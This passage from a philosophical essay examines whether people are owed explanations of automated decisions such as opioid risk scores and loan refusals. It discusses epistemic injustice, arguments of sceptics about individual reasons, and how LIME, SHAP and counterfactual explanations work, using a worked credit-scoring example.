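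Accounts differ on what goes into the scores. KFF Health News describes platforms that draw on the states' prescription data. *Dosing Discrimination* (Oliva, 2022), which Pozzi relies on, reports that the company also uses court records and histories of criminal activity and sexual trauma. According to Pozzi, the company has not disclosed enough about its data for outsiders to validate the results.

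Her main example is a woman called Kathryn, whose story appeared in *Wired* in 2021. A hospital gave Kathryn opioids for severe pain from endometriosis. A couple of days later, it sent her home without explanation, although she was still unwell, and her gynaecologist stopped treating her. She had a very high risk score, which nobody had told her about. She later worked out that strong medicine for her sick pets had probably raised the score, but she could not get her record cleared.

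Kathryn had a word for what the score suggested about her, addiction, and she knew that its established medical definition did not fit her. Pozzi argues that the software in effect replaces this definition with one based on indirect signs, such as the number of doctors a patient sees or how far she travels to a pharmacy. Doctors then treat the result as knowledge about the patient, and neither they nor she can correct it. Pozzi also thinks the scores harm communication between doctors and patients. She quotes interviews in which one doctor described keeping the monitoring database secret from patients as far as possible, and another described leaving the room to fetch a patient's report and then confronting her with it. The burden falls mostly on people who are already at a disadvantage, such as people in rural areas, who travel further for their medicine, and seriously ill people, who see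 more specialists.

Pozzi calls this combination automated hermeneutical appropriation, in which a system has taken over setting shared meanings and people cannot overrule it. Fricker hoped that an attentive enough listener could partly make up for hermeneutical injustice. But a doctor who listens to Kathryn and believes her still risks being labelled an overprescriber and even losing her own licence.

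Bamboo Health's *Understanding NarxCare* (2023) describes a more modest role for the overdose score. It presents the score as a prompt to look more closely at a patient's prescription history and warns clinicians not to use it in place of their own judgment. Pozzi argues that daily practice contradicts such statements, and a patient's account published by LAist illustrates her point. As the patient waited for a scan before a hip replacement, a man told her that her score was so high that he couldn't give her any narcotics. The patient learned a reason for the decision, but not why the score was high or whether it was right. In 2023, the Center for U.S. Policy asked the Food and Drug Administration to take the software off the market. According to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*, the agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds, so its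 decision did not settle whether the scores are sound.

Some of what went wrong for Kathryn has little to do with making sense of events. Once she had worked out the likely cause, she mostly needed someone who would believe her and could change the record. Pozzi's later dissertation, *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (2024), treats this loss of credibility as an injustice in its own right and argues that a score affects how far a doctor trusts a patient whether or not the score is accurate. The doctors Pozzi quotes were also talking about reports from the monitoring databases, so this kind of secrecy doesn't require an algorithm.

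### How the two ideas differ

A person feels hermeneutic harm but can suffer hermeneutical injustice without noticing. The woman who sees only low-paid jobs, for example, may be content. The business owner with the unreadable report is distressed, but society has the concepts needed to explain her refusal, and an expert could in principle explain it. Rebera and colleagues suggest that she may instead have received less information than she was due. Mollema (2025) explains in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* that philosophers call this a distributive form of epistemic injustice because it concerns how a society shares out goods such as education and expertise. Symons and Alvarado (2022) point out in *Epistemic injustice and data science technologies* that not every harm to someone's standing as a knower is unjust.

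Kathryn suffered in both ways, and one can lead to the other. A person who keeps failing to make sense of what institutions do to her may lose confidence in her own judgment. COHUBICOL's *automated hermeneutical injustice*, which draws on Fricker, warns that such people are less likely to find the courage to contest a decision.

Suffering and injustice also support different claims. If the lender owed reasons only to prevent suffering, it would owe more to an anxious applicant than to a calm one it had treated the same way. A claim based on injustice doesn't depend on the applicant's temperament, so it better supports a general duty to disclose. Considering suffering is more useful for deciding how an institution should deliver its reasons and which decisions call for a conversation instead of a letter.

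### False but comforting explanations

If people need reasons to make sense of events, a false story might serve them as well as a true one. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it had already lent all its available money that month. This is untrue, but it fits what she believes about banks and herself, and she stops worrying. Rebera and colleagues seem to have to count this as a success, because they hold that when an account is consistent and fits a person's expectations, its truth is "of secondary importance" for sense-making. They cite psychological work on how illusions help people cope.

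Rebera and colleagues partly answer this by saying that a good account must also last. A wildly untrue story will probably clash with the person's other beliefs or with what other people tell her. For example, the applicant might reapply the next month with the same figures and be refused again. But this safeguard is weakest when decisions are automated. She cannot inspect the formula, and if Milano and Prunkl are right about fragmentation, she may have nobody to compare her experience with, so a plausible lie could last for years. Rebera and colleagues also warn that too much emphasis on psychologically fitting explanations could help bad actors manipulate people.

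Hermeneutical injustice is a stronger reason to insist that explanations be true. Milano and Prunkl describe a rejected job applicant who is satisfied with a plausible explanation, such as a missing qualification. Statistics would show that the employer's policy disadvantages her demographic group and that the explanation is misleading. They call this a form of gaslighting. Her satisfaction does not remove the injustice, and it makes it less likely that anyone will discover it.

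Even a true explanation can have this effect. The lender could tell the applicant that two more years in her job would have got her the loan. But suppose women in the area change jobs more often because they care for relatives, and they repay just as reliably as men who have been in their jobs longer. The explanation would be accurate about her score but would still hide that the rule penalizes these women for job changes that don't make them less reliable borrowers.

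A recipient's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is good. Someone has to check separately whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision, and whether the rule behind the decision treats groups fairly. Satisfaction still matters, since the business owner's report may have been accurate but was no use to her. When an institution cannot find out why its system refused someone, it should say so. Rebera and colleagues note that even labelling an event "inexplicable" can help a person come to terms with it, so the institution need not invent a reason to console the person.

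## The view that accuracy and audits can replace individual reasons

If someone has to check a system for accuracy and fairness anyway, those checks might be enough on their own. Sceptics about individual reasons think an institution treats people properly when it uses a well-tested system and can show that it works. They would require the lender to publish its error rates, submit to audits and fix the faults auditors find, but not to tell the refused applicant why she scored 22.

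The hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is good evidence for this view. Explaining any one patient's score would not have exposed the fault, which the researchers found by comparing scores with illness across almost 50,000 people. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) criticises the sceptics but sets out their case in detail, including Krishnan's (2020) argument that auditors can detect discrimination by comparing a system's outcomes across groups, and that developers can then reduce it without understanding the model's inner workings.

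Buijsman thinks the sceptics' position fits what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, although the sceptics do not use that term. A criminal trial is a just procedure if it reaches the right verdict often enough, even though it sometimes convicts an innocent person. Likewise, the lender could defend a refusal by showing that its system usually identifies who will repay, even if it was wrong about this applicant. In medicine, London (2019) argues that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work. If hospitals preferred a less accurate diagnostic system because they could explain it, some patients would go undiagnosed and others would have needless tests.

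### When nobody can state the criteria in advance

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz ask whether the interest in informed self-advocacy can support a right to explanation. They argue that an explanation serves this interest only if it is reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning others can check it independently. They claim that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where decision-makers have to discover the criteria as they go.

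An editor choosing first novels faces this problem. She cannot write down what makes a novel worth publishing, because the next good one may succeed in a way she has never seen. Suppose the publisher tells her to give every rejected author true reasons that the author can check. She might write that the narrator's voice did not hold her attention, which is true, but the author cannot check it. She could cite the manuscript's length, which the author can check, but it had nothing to do with her decision. To give reasons that are both true and checkable, she would have to start choosing novels by features such as length, and she would choose worse ones.

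The lender could be in a similar position if it replaced its formula with a neural network trained on every transaction in its applicants' bank accounts. The network might identify good borrowers whom the formula rejects, using combinations of spending habits that nobody at the lender had thought of. If the lender then had to give every applicant reasons they could check, it might have to go back to its three features and again refuse some people who would have repaid their loans.

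Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself justify a general right to what they call thick explanation, because demanding such explanations would systematically make decisions worse. They accept that institutions sometimes owe them on grounds of legality, fairness and trust. For example, an employer might have to show that it did not reject someone for an unlawful reason, even if the candidate could not use the information to plan her career.

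The lender could accept this argument and still provide much of what self-advocacy requires. It could show the applicant the debt ratio of 0.40 in her file and let her correct it, without simplifying its network. It could also tell her what the system predicts and why the lender thinks this is a fair basis for lending, which is close to what Vredenburgh asks for. The conflict arises when the applicant must also be able to check how the criteria combined in her own case.

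Many important decisions also have criteria that are set in advance. The law usually defines who qualifies for a welfare benefit, and an agency should not look for criteria of its own. Lending is an intermediate case, since the lender knows it wants repayment but has to discover what predicts it. It can therefore test whether a model that applicants could check would predict repayment just as well. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate, and researchers who favour readable models have made their own measurements.

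The argument works best where success is hard to define, as it is for novels and perhaps for senior jobs. But that also makes it hard to show that an opaque system is more accurate. If nobody can say what makes a good manager, it is hard to count how often the system finds one. An employer would need some independent way to recognise good decisions before it could claim that explanations led it to make fewer of them.

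### Human decisions are opaque too

People rarely demand a full account of how a loan officer's mind worked. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that critics hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill opposes an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to complain that these systems should be more transparent.

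Some evidence supports the first premise. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other picture and asked why they had picked it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had never made. A loan officer who says that an applicant had too much debt may also be making up a reason after the fact. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Bonezzi and colleagues suggest people ask more of algorithms because they mistakenly believe they understand human decisions.

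On this view, automated systems could meet the same modest standard as people. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that an incomplete explanation is often enough for someone to assess whether a decision is justified. According to Peters, Zerilli would require explanations of a system to predict its outputs at least as accurately as officials' explanations predict the officials' own decisions.

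People and machines could be equally opaque without either being transparent enough. A loan officer and a neural network may both leave an applicant guessing at the reasons for a decision, and she could reasonably complain about both. Vredenburgh's argument applied to bureaucracies long before they used machine learning. Günther and Kasirzadeh go further in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, arguing that some situations justify a higher standard of transparency for algorithms than for people.

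Peters disputes the first premise, arguing that people who give a reason for a decision tend to commit themselves to that reason. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of relevant experience, then hires someone with even less. Her colleagues will criticise her for inconsistency. Most people want to avoid such criticism, so they try to act in line with the reasons they have given. A reason that was inaccurate when the recruiter gave it can therefore start to guide what she does. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping.

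A separate program that explains a model's outputs has no such effect on the model. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, in a population where ethnicity correlates with age. The explanation program might report that a prisoner's age led to the prediction. This would remain false however often the program repeated it, unless a programmer noticed and corrected the error. Peters also thinks such explanations can mislead people, who are used to dealing with other humans and may assume that whoever gives a reason will stand by it.

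His evidence comes partly from later versions of the experiment with faces. When researchers showed participants the same pairs again, those who had been tricked kept choosing the face they had defended, not the one they originally preferred. Another team misled people about their own answers to policy questions. Many accepted the false answers as their own, and the change in their views was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the false answers.

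These experiments show that people stick to a position once they have defended it, but not that a loan officer who cites debt when rejecting one applicant will weigh debt the same way for the next hundred. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than machine decisions. He acknowledges that people do not always act on the reasons they give, and he knows of no study that directly compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

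Mindshaping also helps some decision subjects more than others. Peters accepts that giving a reason cannot change what caused a past decision. If the loan officer refused the applicant because of her accent and then blamed her debt, his new commitment to judging people by their debt might help her when she reapplies, but the false reason would mislead her if she wanted to contest the refusal. A lender could also make the same commitment on behalf of its software by publishing its reasons, testing whether the model follows them and retraining it if it doesn't. This would take auditing as well as explanation, since the lender would have to find out whether the reasons it gave were true.

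### Whether a general right asks too much

Some sceptics accept that explanations can be valuable but deny that everyone has a right to them. Taylor, following Vredenburgh, holds that a right must justify the burden it imposes. To judge that burden, she works out what a useful explanation of an automated decision must contain. It must identify difference makers, the factors without which the decision would have gone differently, in a way that suits the purpose of the person asking.

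People ask for explanations of automated decisions for several purposes. A refused borrower may want to know what to change before she reapplies, and a short list of the factors that made the difference could tell her. If she wants to know whether the lender treated her fairly, she also needs to know how it applies its criteria to other people. Someone worried about wider social harm needs to know still more. For example, Taylor discusses video recommendations that may draw viewers towards conspiracy theories, an effect that no explanation of a single recommendation would reveal. She recommends judging systems by their outcomes instead, and cites Microsoft's guide to impact assessment and New York City's law on automated hiring, which relies partly on audits.

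Taylor also thinks it is a mistake to expect reasons from a machine. In a passage quoted on downes.ca, she says that asking for reasons treats the source of a decision as a rational being, and she compares asking an automated system for them to asking a cloud why it rained. This is fair criticism of anyone who thinks the loan formula had motives. But unlike rain, the loan decision depended on people's choices. The lender's staff chose to predict repayment and set the threshold at 30, and the applicant can ask the lender why.

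In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider several versions of the right, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right to a general explanation of the whole system. They argue that each version is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some alternative at securing what people need. They also object that defenders of the right expect more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of policy based on natural and social science. For example, a central bank may raise interest rates based on an economic model, and a homeowner whose mortgage payments go up as a result gets no personal explanation.

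The comparison with policy is weaker for decisions about a particular person. A lender judges the applicant it refuses, whereas the central bank makes no judgment about the homeowner. Institutions often owe people reasons for decisions about them individually, as US creditors do when they refuse credit. A duty to give reasons for serious decisions against individuals, whether made by a person or a machine, would not treat automated systems as a special case.

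Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision about one person, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. But people often have rights that matter only in rare cases. Even if most convictions are correct, convicted people have good reason to want a right of appeal. It is also hard to know how rare these cases are. If a lender has recorded someone else's debts in an applicant's file, an audit of its overall error rate will not reveal the mistake, and she may never find out unless the lender tells her which figures it used. Carmen Arroyo was in that position when the screening company would not say what was on her son's record.

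Another reply appeals to democracy. Seth Lazar, whose argument both Taylor and Buijsman discuss, holds that automated systems give some people power over others and that the public must be able to tell whether they are using it legitimately. Good results would not be enough, just as governing well would not by itself make a ruler legitimate. This argument counters the claim that good outcomes are sufficient, and it supports a duty to explain the system to the public. It gives less support to an individual who wants reasons for the decision in her own case, and it does not show that everyone is owed such reasons.

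### Whether experts should vouch for the system

A detailed explanation is of little use to someone who cannot interpret it, so on this view experts should examine the system and the public should rely on their verdict. Huang and Grote propose this for judging whether a model is reliable in general. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, compare it to trust in medicines. People have trusted paracetamol to relieve pain for decades, although nobody fully understands how it works. They trust it because of institutions such as clinical trials, regulators and their own doctors.

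Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model nobody can explain, provided it is reliable and justifiable. By justifiable they mean, roughly, that there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. Their example is a system that allocates donated organs. Knowing how the software computed each patient's priority would not settle whether the right people were getting the organs, which is a moral question about the overall pattern of allocation.

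There is some evidence that explanations can mislead non-experts. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes an experiment in which people made diagnoses with help from a language model. The model's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the model was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the model gave them bad advice with a convincing rationale.

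Doctors know more than patients about diagnosis, but a loan applicant knows her own debts better than the lender's experts do, even if she knows nothing about statistics. She is therefore better placed to notice that 0.40 is the wrong figure. Experts can better judge whether the formula works across all applicants, but that is no reason to keep the figure from her.

Babic and colleagues' own example shows why people might want to examine a system for themselves. They imagine an organ allocation system that is simple, transparent and fair except that it lowers the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. They use it to show that understanding a system does not always increase trust, since anyone who learned about the rule would trust the system less. But that loss of trust would be justified. Patients who did not know about the rule would go on trusting a system that treated some of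 them arbitrarily, and would have to hope that an expert noticed.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk worries more about the power experts would gain. She argues that when governments publish technical details that ordinary people cannot follow, they mostly empower AI experts from private companies. These experts become unelected and unaccountable intermediaries, who can obscure the details as well as evaluate them. The problem seems worse if the public gets only the experts' verdict. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that institutions may abuse people's trust. Experts can also test for the wrong thing, as the Society of Actuaries did when it judged ten products like the hospital software by how well they predicted cost.

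Pamuk's alternative is a system-level justification, a public account in ordinary language of how a system distributes benefits and burdens and why that distribution meets standards that citizens have set politically. She discusses the "Catch and Revoke" policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool searched foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. According to news reports, there were 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The government did not explain how it was using the tool or show the students any evidence, so the public could not properly question the policy. Statisticians could have measured the tool's error rate, but it was for citizens to decide whether the government should revoke visas over social media posts at all.

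This answers the competence argument without requiring everyone to understand machine learning. However, a student whose visa the government revoked would still need to know which post had counted against her. She could read a public, clear and even convincing justification of the whole policy and still not learn that the tool had confused her account with someone else's.

### When a more accurate model makes decisions worse

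Each of these arguments depends on the assumption that better models lead to better decisions. Buijsman questions this assumption on the sceptics' own terms. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision, so the result depends on how that person uses the model's output. Officials gain nothing from good advice they ignore, and they will pass on the model's mistakes if they stop paying attention.

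Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They gave an answer, saw the output of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, and could then change their minds. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without the system and 53.9 per cent with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases, so they made little use of its much greater accuracy.

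Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate made worse decisions overall than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked on less of the material. An employer that compared the two systems only on accuracy would have chosen the one that led to worse decisions.

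A third study involved 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On a business problem for which GPT-4 lacked some of the context, consultants who used it gave answers 23 per cent worse than colleagues who worked without it. Those who had brief training in using it did even worse. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models might solve that problem, but people may check a better model's work even less.

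It is less clear that explanations would solve this. Buijsman reports that the usual kinds, such as scores for each feature's importance, have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments and have not helped them predict what the system will do. He infers that these explanations give people no real understanding. In a few studies, researchers designed explanations to make the system's answers easier to check, and people then relied on the system less blindly and performed better. He admits that the evidence is limited.

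Explanations might also improve results after the decision by helping people get mistakes corrected. Suppose an opaque model makes 80 mistakes in every 1,000 loan decisions and a simpler one makes 100. If the simpler model's reasons allow applicants to get 30 mistakes reversed, while those judged by the opaque model can get only 5 reversed, the simpler model leaves 70 wrong decisions standing and the opaque one 75. In this invented example, the model that is less accurate at first leaves fewer wrong decisions in the end. A criminal trial, the usual illustration of Rawls's idea, likewise tries to reach the right verdict partly by letting the accused answer the evidence and appeal.

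The objection from human oversight does not apply to every system. The Information Commissioner's Office found that many British employers who automate recruitment are probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement. A distracted recruiter cannot make the output of such a system worse, so a sceptic could conclude that institutions should remove the human instead of adding explanations. The point about correcting mistakes would still hold, perhaps more strongly, because nobody would have looked at the decision before it took effect. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument against it.

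He recommends that opaque models can still have a role in important decisions, provided people can explain the final decision without referring to the model's output. For instance, the lender might use a neural network to find suspicious entries in applicants' files, then have an officer check them and decide by published criteria. The applicant would get the officer's reasons, and the network could remain opaque.

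### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

An institution could test much of this by comparing whole procedures instead of models. A lender might randomly assign each application to an opaque model acting alone, the same model with an officer who can overrule it, or a simpler model whose reasons go to the officer and the applicant, then count the wrong decisions that remain after all appeals. Wrongful refusals are hard to count because refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so the lender would have to approve some applicants at random, whatever their scores. If the opaque model still led to the fewest wrong decisions, sceptics of individual reasons would have a much stronger case than test accuracy alone provides.

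A second trial could test Karlan and Kugelberg's claim that explanations rarely catch anything that other methods would miss. The lender could take a random sample of refused applicants and give half of them their recorded figures and the reasons for the refusal, and the other half only the outcome. It would then compare how many refusals each group got reversed on good grounds, and have auditors who had not seen the complaints look for the same errors. If the first group got many more refusals reversed, that would support giving individual reasons. But if the auditors found nearly all the errors, the money might do more good spent on audits.

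The comparison that Peters says is missing would help assess the double standard. Researchers could record the reasons that loan officers and explanation programs give for a set of decisions, then ask other people to use those reasons to predict the next set. Better predictions from the officers' reasons would support Peters, although they would not show that the officers had correctly explained their past decisions.

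No trial would settle whether people are owed reasons that make no difference to the outcome. Buijsman describes the view that it matters whether people could influence an outcome themselves, even if the result would have been the same. People who hold this view can accept every finding in the sceptics' favour and still think that the lender owes the applicant an explanation, but they would have to say how many extra wrong refusals they would accept in order to provide it.

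## The view that explanation methods can supply the reasons

If the lender could keep a complex model for its decisions and work out the reasons afterwards, it would not have to choose between accuracy and explanation. Much XAI research pursues this through post-hoc explanations, which are computed by a separate method once the model has produced its output. Two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, produce feature attributions, which score how much each feature counted for or against an output. A counterfactual explanation instead states how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to change.

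In their general form, all three methods need only the ability to enter figures into a model and see the result. The loan formula is simple enough to understand without them, which makes it easy to see what each method shows and what it leaves out.

### Fitting a simple model near one case

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). A model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply for people similar to one particular person, much as a short stretch of a winding road is almost straight. LIME describes the model's behaviour only for those people.

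To explain the loan refusal, an analyst would invent several thousand applicants by altering the real applicant's figures, and run each one through the model to get a score. She would then weight the invented applicants by how closely they resemble the real one. Finally, she would fit a simple model to all these scores, usually a weighted sum of a few features, so that errors on the closest cases count most. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

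Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

f(z) is the complex model's score for an invented applicant z, and g(z) is the simple model's score for the same person. The weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the real applicant, and the analyst chooses how quickly. Ω(g) penalizes complexity and can rule out any explanation that uses more than, say, five features.

With the loan formula, raising the applicant's income from 38 to 40 gives a score of 24, lowering her debt ratio to 0.35 gives 25, and adding a third year in her job gives 26. The analyst would recover the weights of 1, −60 and 4 from enough scores like these, because the formula is already a weighted sum. Suppose the lender instead used a neural network that ignored the debt ratio of anyone earning more than 60. LIME would show that debt matters a great deal near this applicant and not at all near someone earning 80. Each result would be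 right for the person concerned but would not describe the whole network.

Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Accuracy tests on posts from the same collection would not reveal this problem, because those posts contain the same accidental pattern.

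Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model behaves erratically even close to the applicant, no simple weighted sum will describe it well, although the analyst can measure and report how well the sum fits. The invented applicants are also a random sample, so two runs may produce somewhat different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise because distant samples carry little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty is too large for users to overlook.

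### Dividing the score among the features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team members and the gap between a person's score and a base value as the winnings. The base value is the score one would expect without knowing anything about the person.

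Suppose the average applicant has an income of 42, a debt ratio of 0.30 and 6 years in the job. That gives a base value of 42 − 18 + 24 = 48. The analyst replaces the average figures with the real applicant's, one at a time. Changing the income to 38 lowers the score to 44, so income contributes −4. Changing the debt ratio to 0.40 lowers the score to 38, so debt contributes −6. Changing the years in the job to 2 lowers the score to 22, so years in the job contributes −16.

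The order of the replacements makes no difference with this formula, but it often matters in more complex models. If the lender also took 12 points off anyone who had both a debt ratio above 0.35 and less than three years in the job, the applicant's score would be 10. An analyst who replaced the debt ratio before the years would attribute the whole penalty to the years, because that replacement would complete the combination. In the opposite order, the analyst would attribute it to the debt ratio. Shapley's solution averages over every possible order. Debt comes before years in three of the six orders, so each feature gets half the penalty, and the attributions become −4 for income, −12 for debt and −22 for years.

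The general formula for the share of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, including the empty set. v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in the expected score from adding feature *i* to S. |S| is the number of features in S and *n* is the total number of features. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, and a model with 30 features has more than half a billion sets for each feature, so Lundberg and Lee provide ways to approximate the answer. When the model is a weighted sum and the analyst treats the features as independent, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value and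 the average value. This gives −4, −6 and −16 for the applicant without averaging over orders.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy three conditions. The shares must add up to the actual score, as they do here (48 − 4 − 6 − 16 = 22). A missing feature must get no share. If the model changes so that a feature contributes as much as before or more, its share must not fall. This makes SHAP look much less arbitrary than a method whose weights an analyst picked by trial and error.

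However, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof takes the function v as given, and the choice of v matters. Somebody has to decide what score to expect when a feature is unknown, and therefore whose figures to substitute. *The Explanation Game* (2019) likewise defines such attributions as summing to the difference between the output and a reference value, typically an average output or the output for a baseline case.

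The analyst might reasonably compare the applicant with other recent applicants from her city, where people earn more and change jobs more often. Suppose these applicants average an income of 50, a debt ratio of 0.30 and 3 years in the job, which gives a score of 44.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Share compared with all applicants (score 48) | Share compared with applicants from her city (score 44) |
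|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 38 | −4 | −12 |
| Debt ratio | 0.40 | −6 | −6 |
| Years in job | 2 | −16 | −4 |
| Total | | −26 | −22 |

The "main reason" for her low score has changed from her years in the job to her income, although her figures and the formula are the same. Both columns are correct. One explains her low score by comparing her with a typical applicant, and the other by comparing her with a typical applicant from her city. A letter that gave her only the largest item would also need to state the comparison, or she could draw the wrong conclusion.

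Neither column explains why she fell below the threshold of 30. She was 8 points short, but the attributions divide up a gap of 26 or 22. If she had earned the overall average of 42, she would have scored 26, and with the average debt ratio she would have scored 28, so the lender would have refused her in both cases. She needs a different kind of explanation to find out what would have got her the loan.

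### Finding the smallest change that flips the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to be different. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. This explanation describes how the model's decision depends on facts outside the model, without describing its inner workings.

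For the loan applicant, any one of three changes would have been enough: an income of 46, four years in her job, or a debt ratio of about 0.267. A combination of smaller changes, such as an income of 42 and three years in the job, would also have been enough.

With three features, one can find these by hand. For a complex model, software searches for an altered set of figures x′ that makes this quantity small:

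λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

y′ is the score the person needs, which is 30 here, and f(x′) is the score the model gives to the altered figures. The first term therefore penalises missing the target. The second, d(x, x′), measures how far the altered figures are from the real ones. The software increases λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. This is similar to how developers train a neural network, except that the model's weights stay fixed and the applicant's figures vary.

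Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance like this:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each feature, the software divides the size of the change by the median absolute deviation, which reflects how much that feature usually varies between people. A change of 2,000 in income then counts for less than a change of two years in the job if incomes vary a lot and job tenure doesn't. With this measure, the software also tends to change only a few features, so the result fits in a short sentence.

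The "smallest" change therefore depends on how someone chooses to measure size. If the lender compared the raw numbers, it would recommend a lower debt ratio, since a change of 0.133 is much smaller than 2 or 8. If it instead divides each change by its median deviation, and those deviations are 8 for income, 0.10 for the debt ratio and 4 for years in the job, the distances become 1 for income, 1.33 for debt and 0.5 for years, so two more years is the nearest change. In a population where incomes vary twice as much and the deviation for years is only 1, the nearest change is the higher income. Wachter and colleagues call their measure a sensible first choice that people should refine for the task, and they think giving someone several different counterfactuals will often be better than looking for a single ideal one.

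Their experiments show how much the choice of distance measure matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grades and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, and race limited to its two recorded values, they found that one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, which is impossible. With the distance they recommend, only the exam scores changed for most students, and previous grades stayed the same. For both Black students among the five examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white.

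Those two counterfactuals are evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended. A lender could give a refused applicant a true counterfactual about her income even if its model also penalised her for her race.

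### What defenders claim for these methods

Software can produce explanations of this kind quickly. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees (1,000 in this case), in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a large network's classification of an image took about ten minutes. Vredenburgh worried about the staff time that personal explanations would take, and software removes much of that burden.

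The institution can also keep its model closed. Wachter and colleagues think this matters in practice because companies want to protect trade secrets and prevent gaming, and because a full account of a large model would be useless to most people. They contrast networks of more than ten million parameters with human working memory, which holds about seven items. They would have institutions give counterfactuals to everyone, whether the decision was favourable or not and whether or not a person was involved in making it.

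The claim that people can understand the explanations is most plausible for counterfactuals. Huang and Grote cite psychological research suggesting that, between the ages of about five and twelve, children develop the ability to reason about how past events could have gone differently. SHAP values are harder to understand, because to make sense of "years in job: −16", the applicant has to know that the number is a share of the gap between two scores, and whose score theirs is being compared with.

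Huang and Grote also think that counterfactuals avoid some objections to a right to explanation, because counterfactuals cost institutions little and, under certain conditions, identify the difference makers that Taylor requires of a useful explanation. This is a fair point against more sweeping scepticism. If a lender can tell an applicant truthfully, and at almost no cost, that an income of 46 would have changed its decision, the burden of doing so is not a good reason to withhold that information.

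Another advantage of counterfactuals over attributions is that the lender can check one by entering the altered figures and seeing whether the model approves the application. LIME only approximates a complex model, and critics who want readable models instead can cite mathematical results and deliberate attacks that cast doubt on such approximations. But if the lender keeps its model closed, only the lender can check the counterfactual. The applicant has to trust that it did so, and that it didn't leave out something she would have wanted to know.

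### From an explanation to a plan

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people act, and most later work on counterfactuals has focused on recourse. Huang and Grote describe two moral arguments for recourse. One, from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, is close to Vredenburgh's point about planning. The other, from Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, is that recourse gives people real options, so the advice must be feasible and varied enough to suit different lives.

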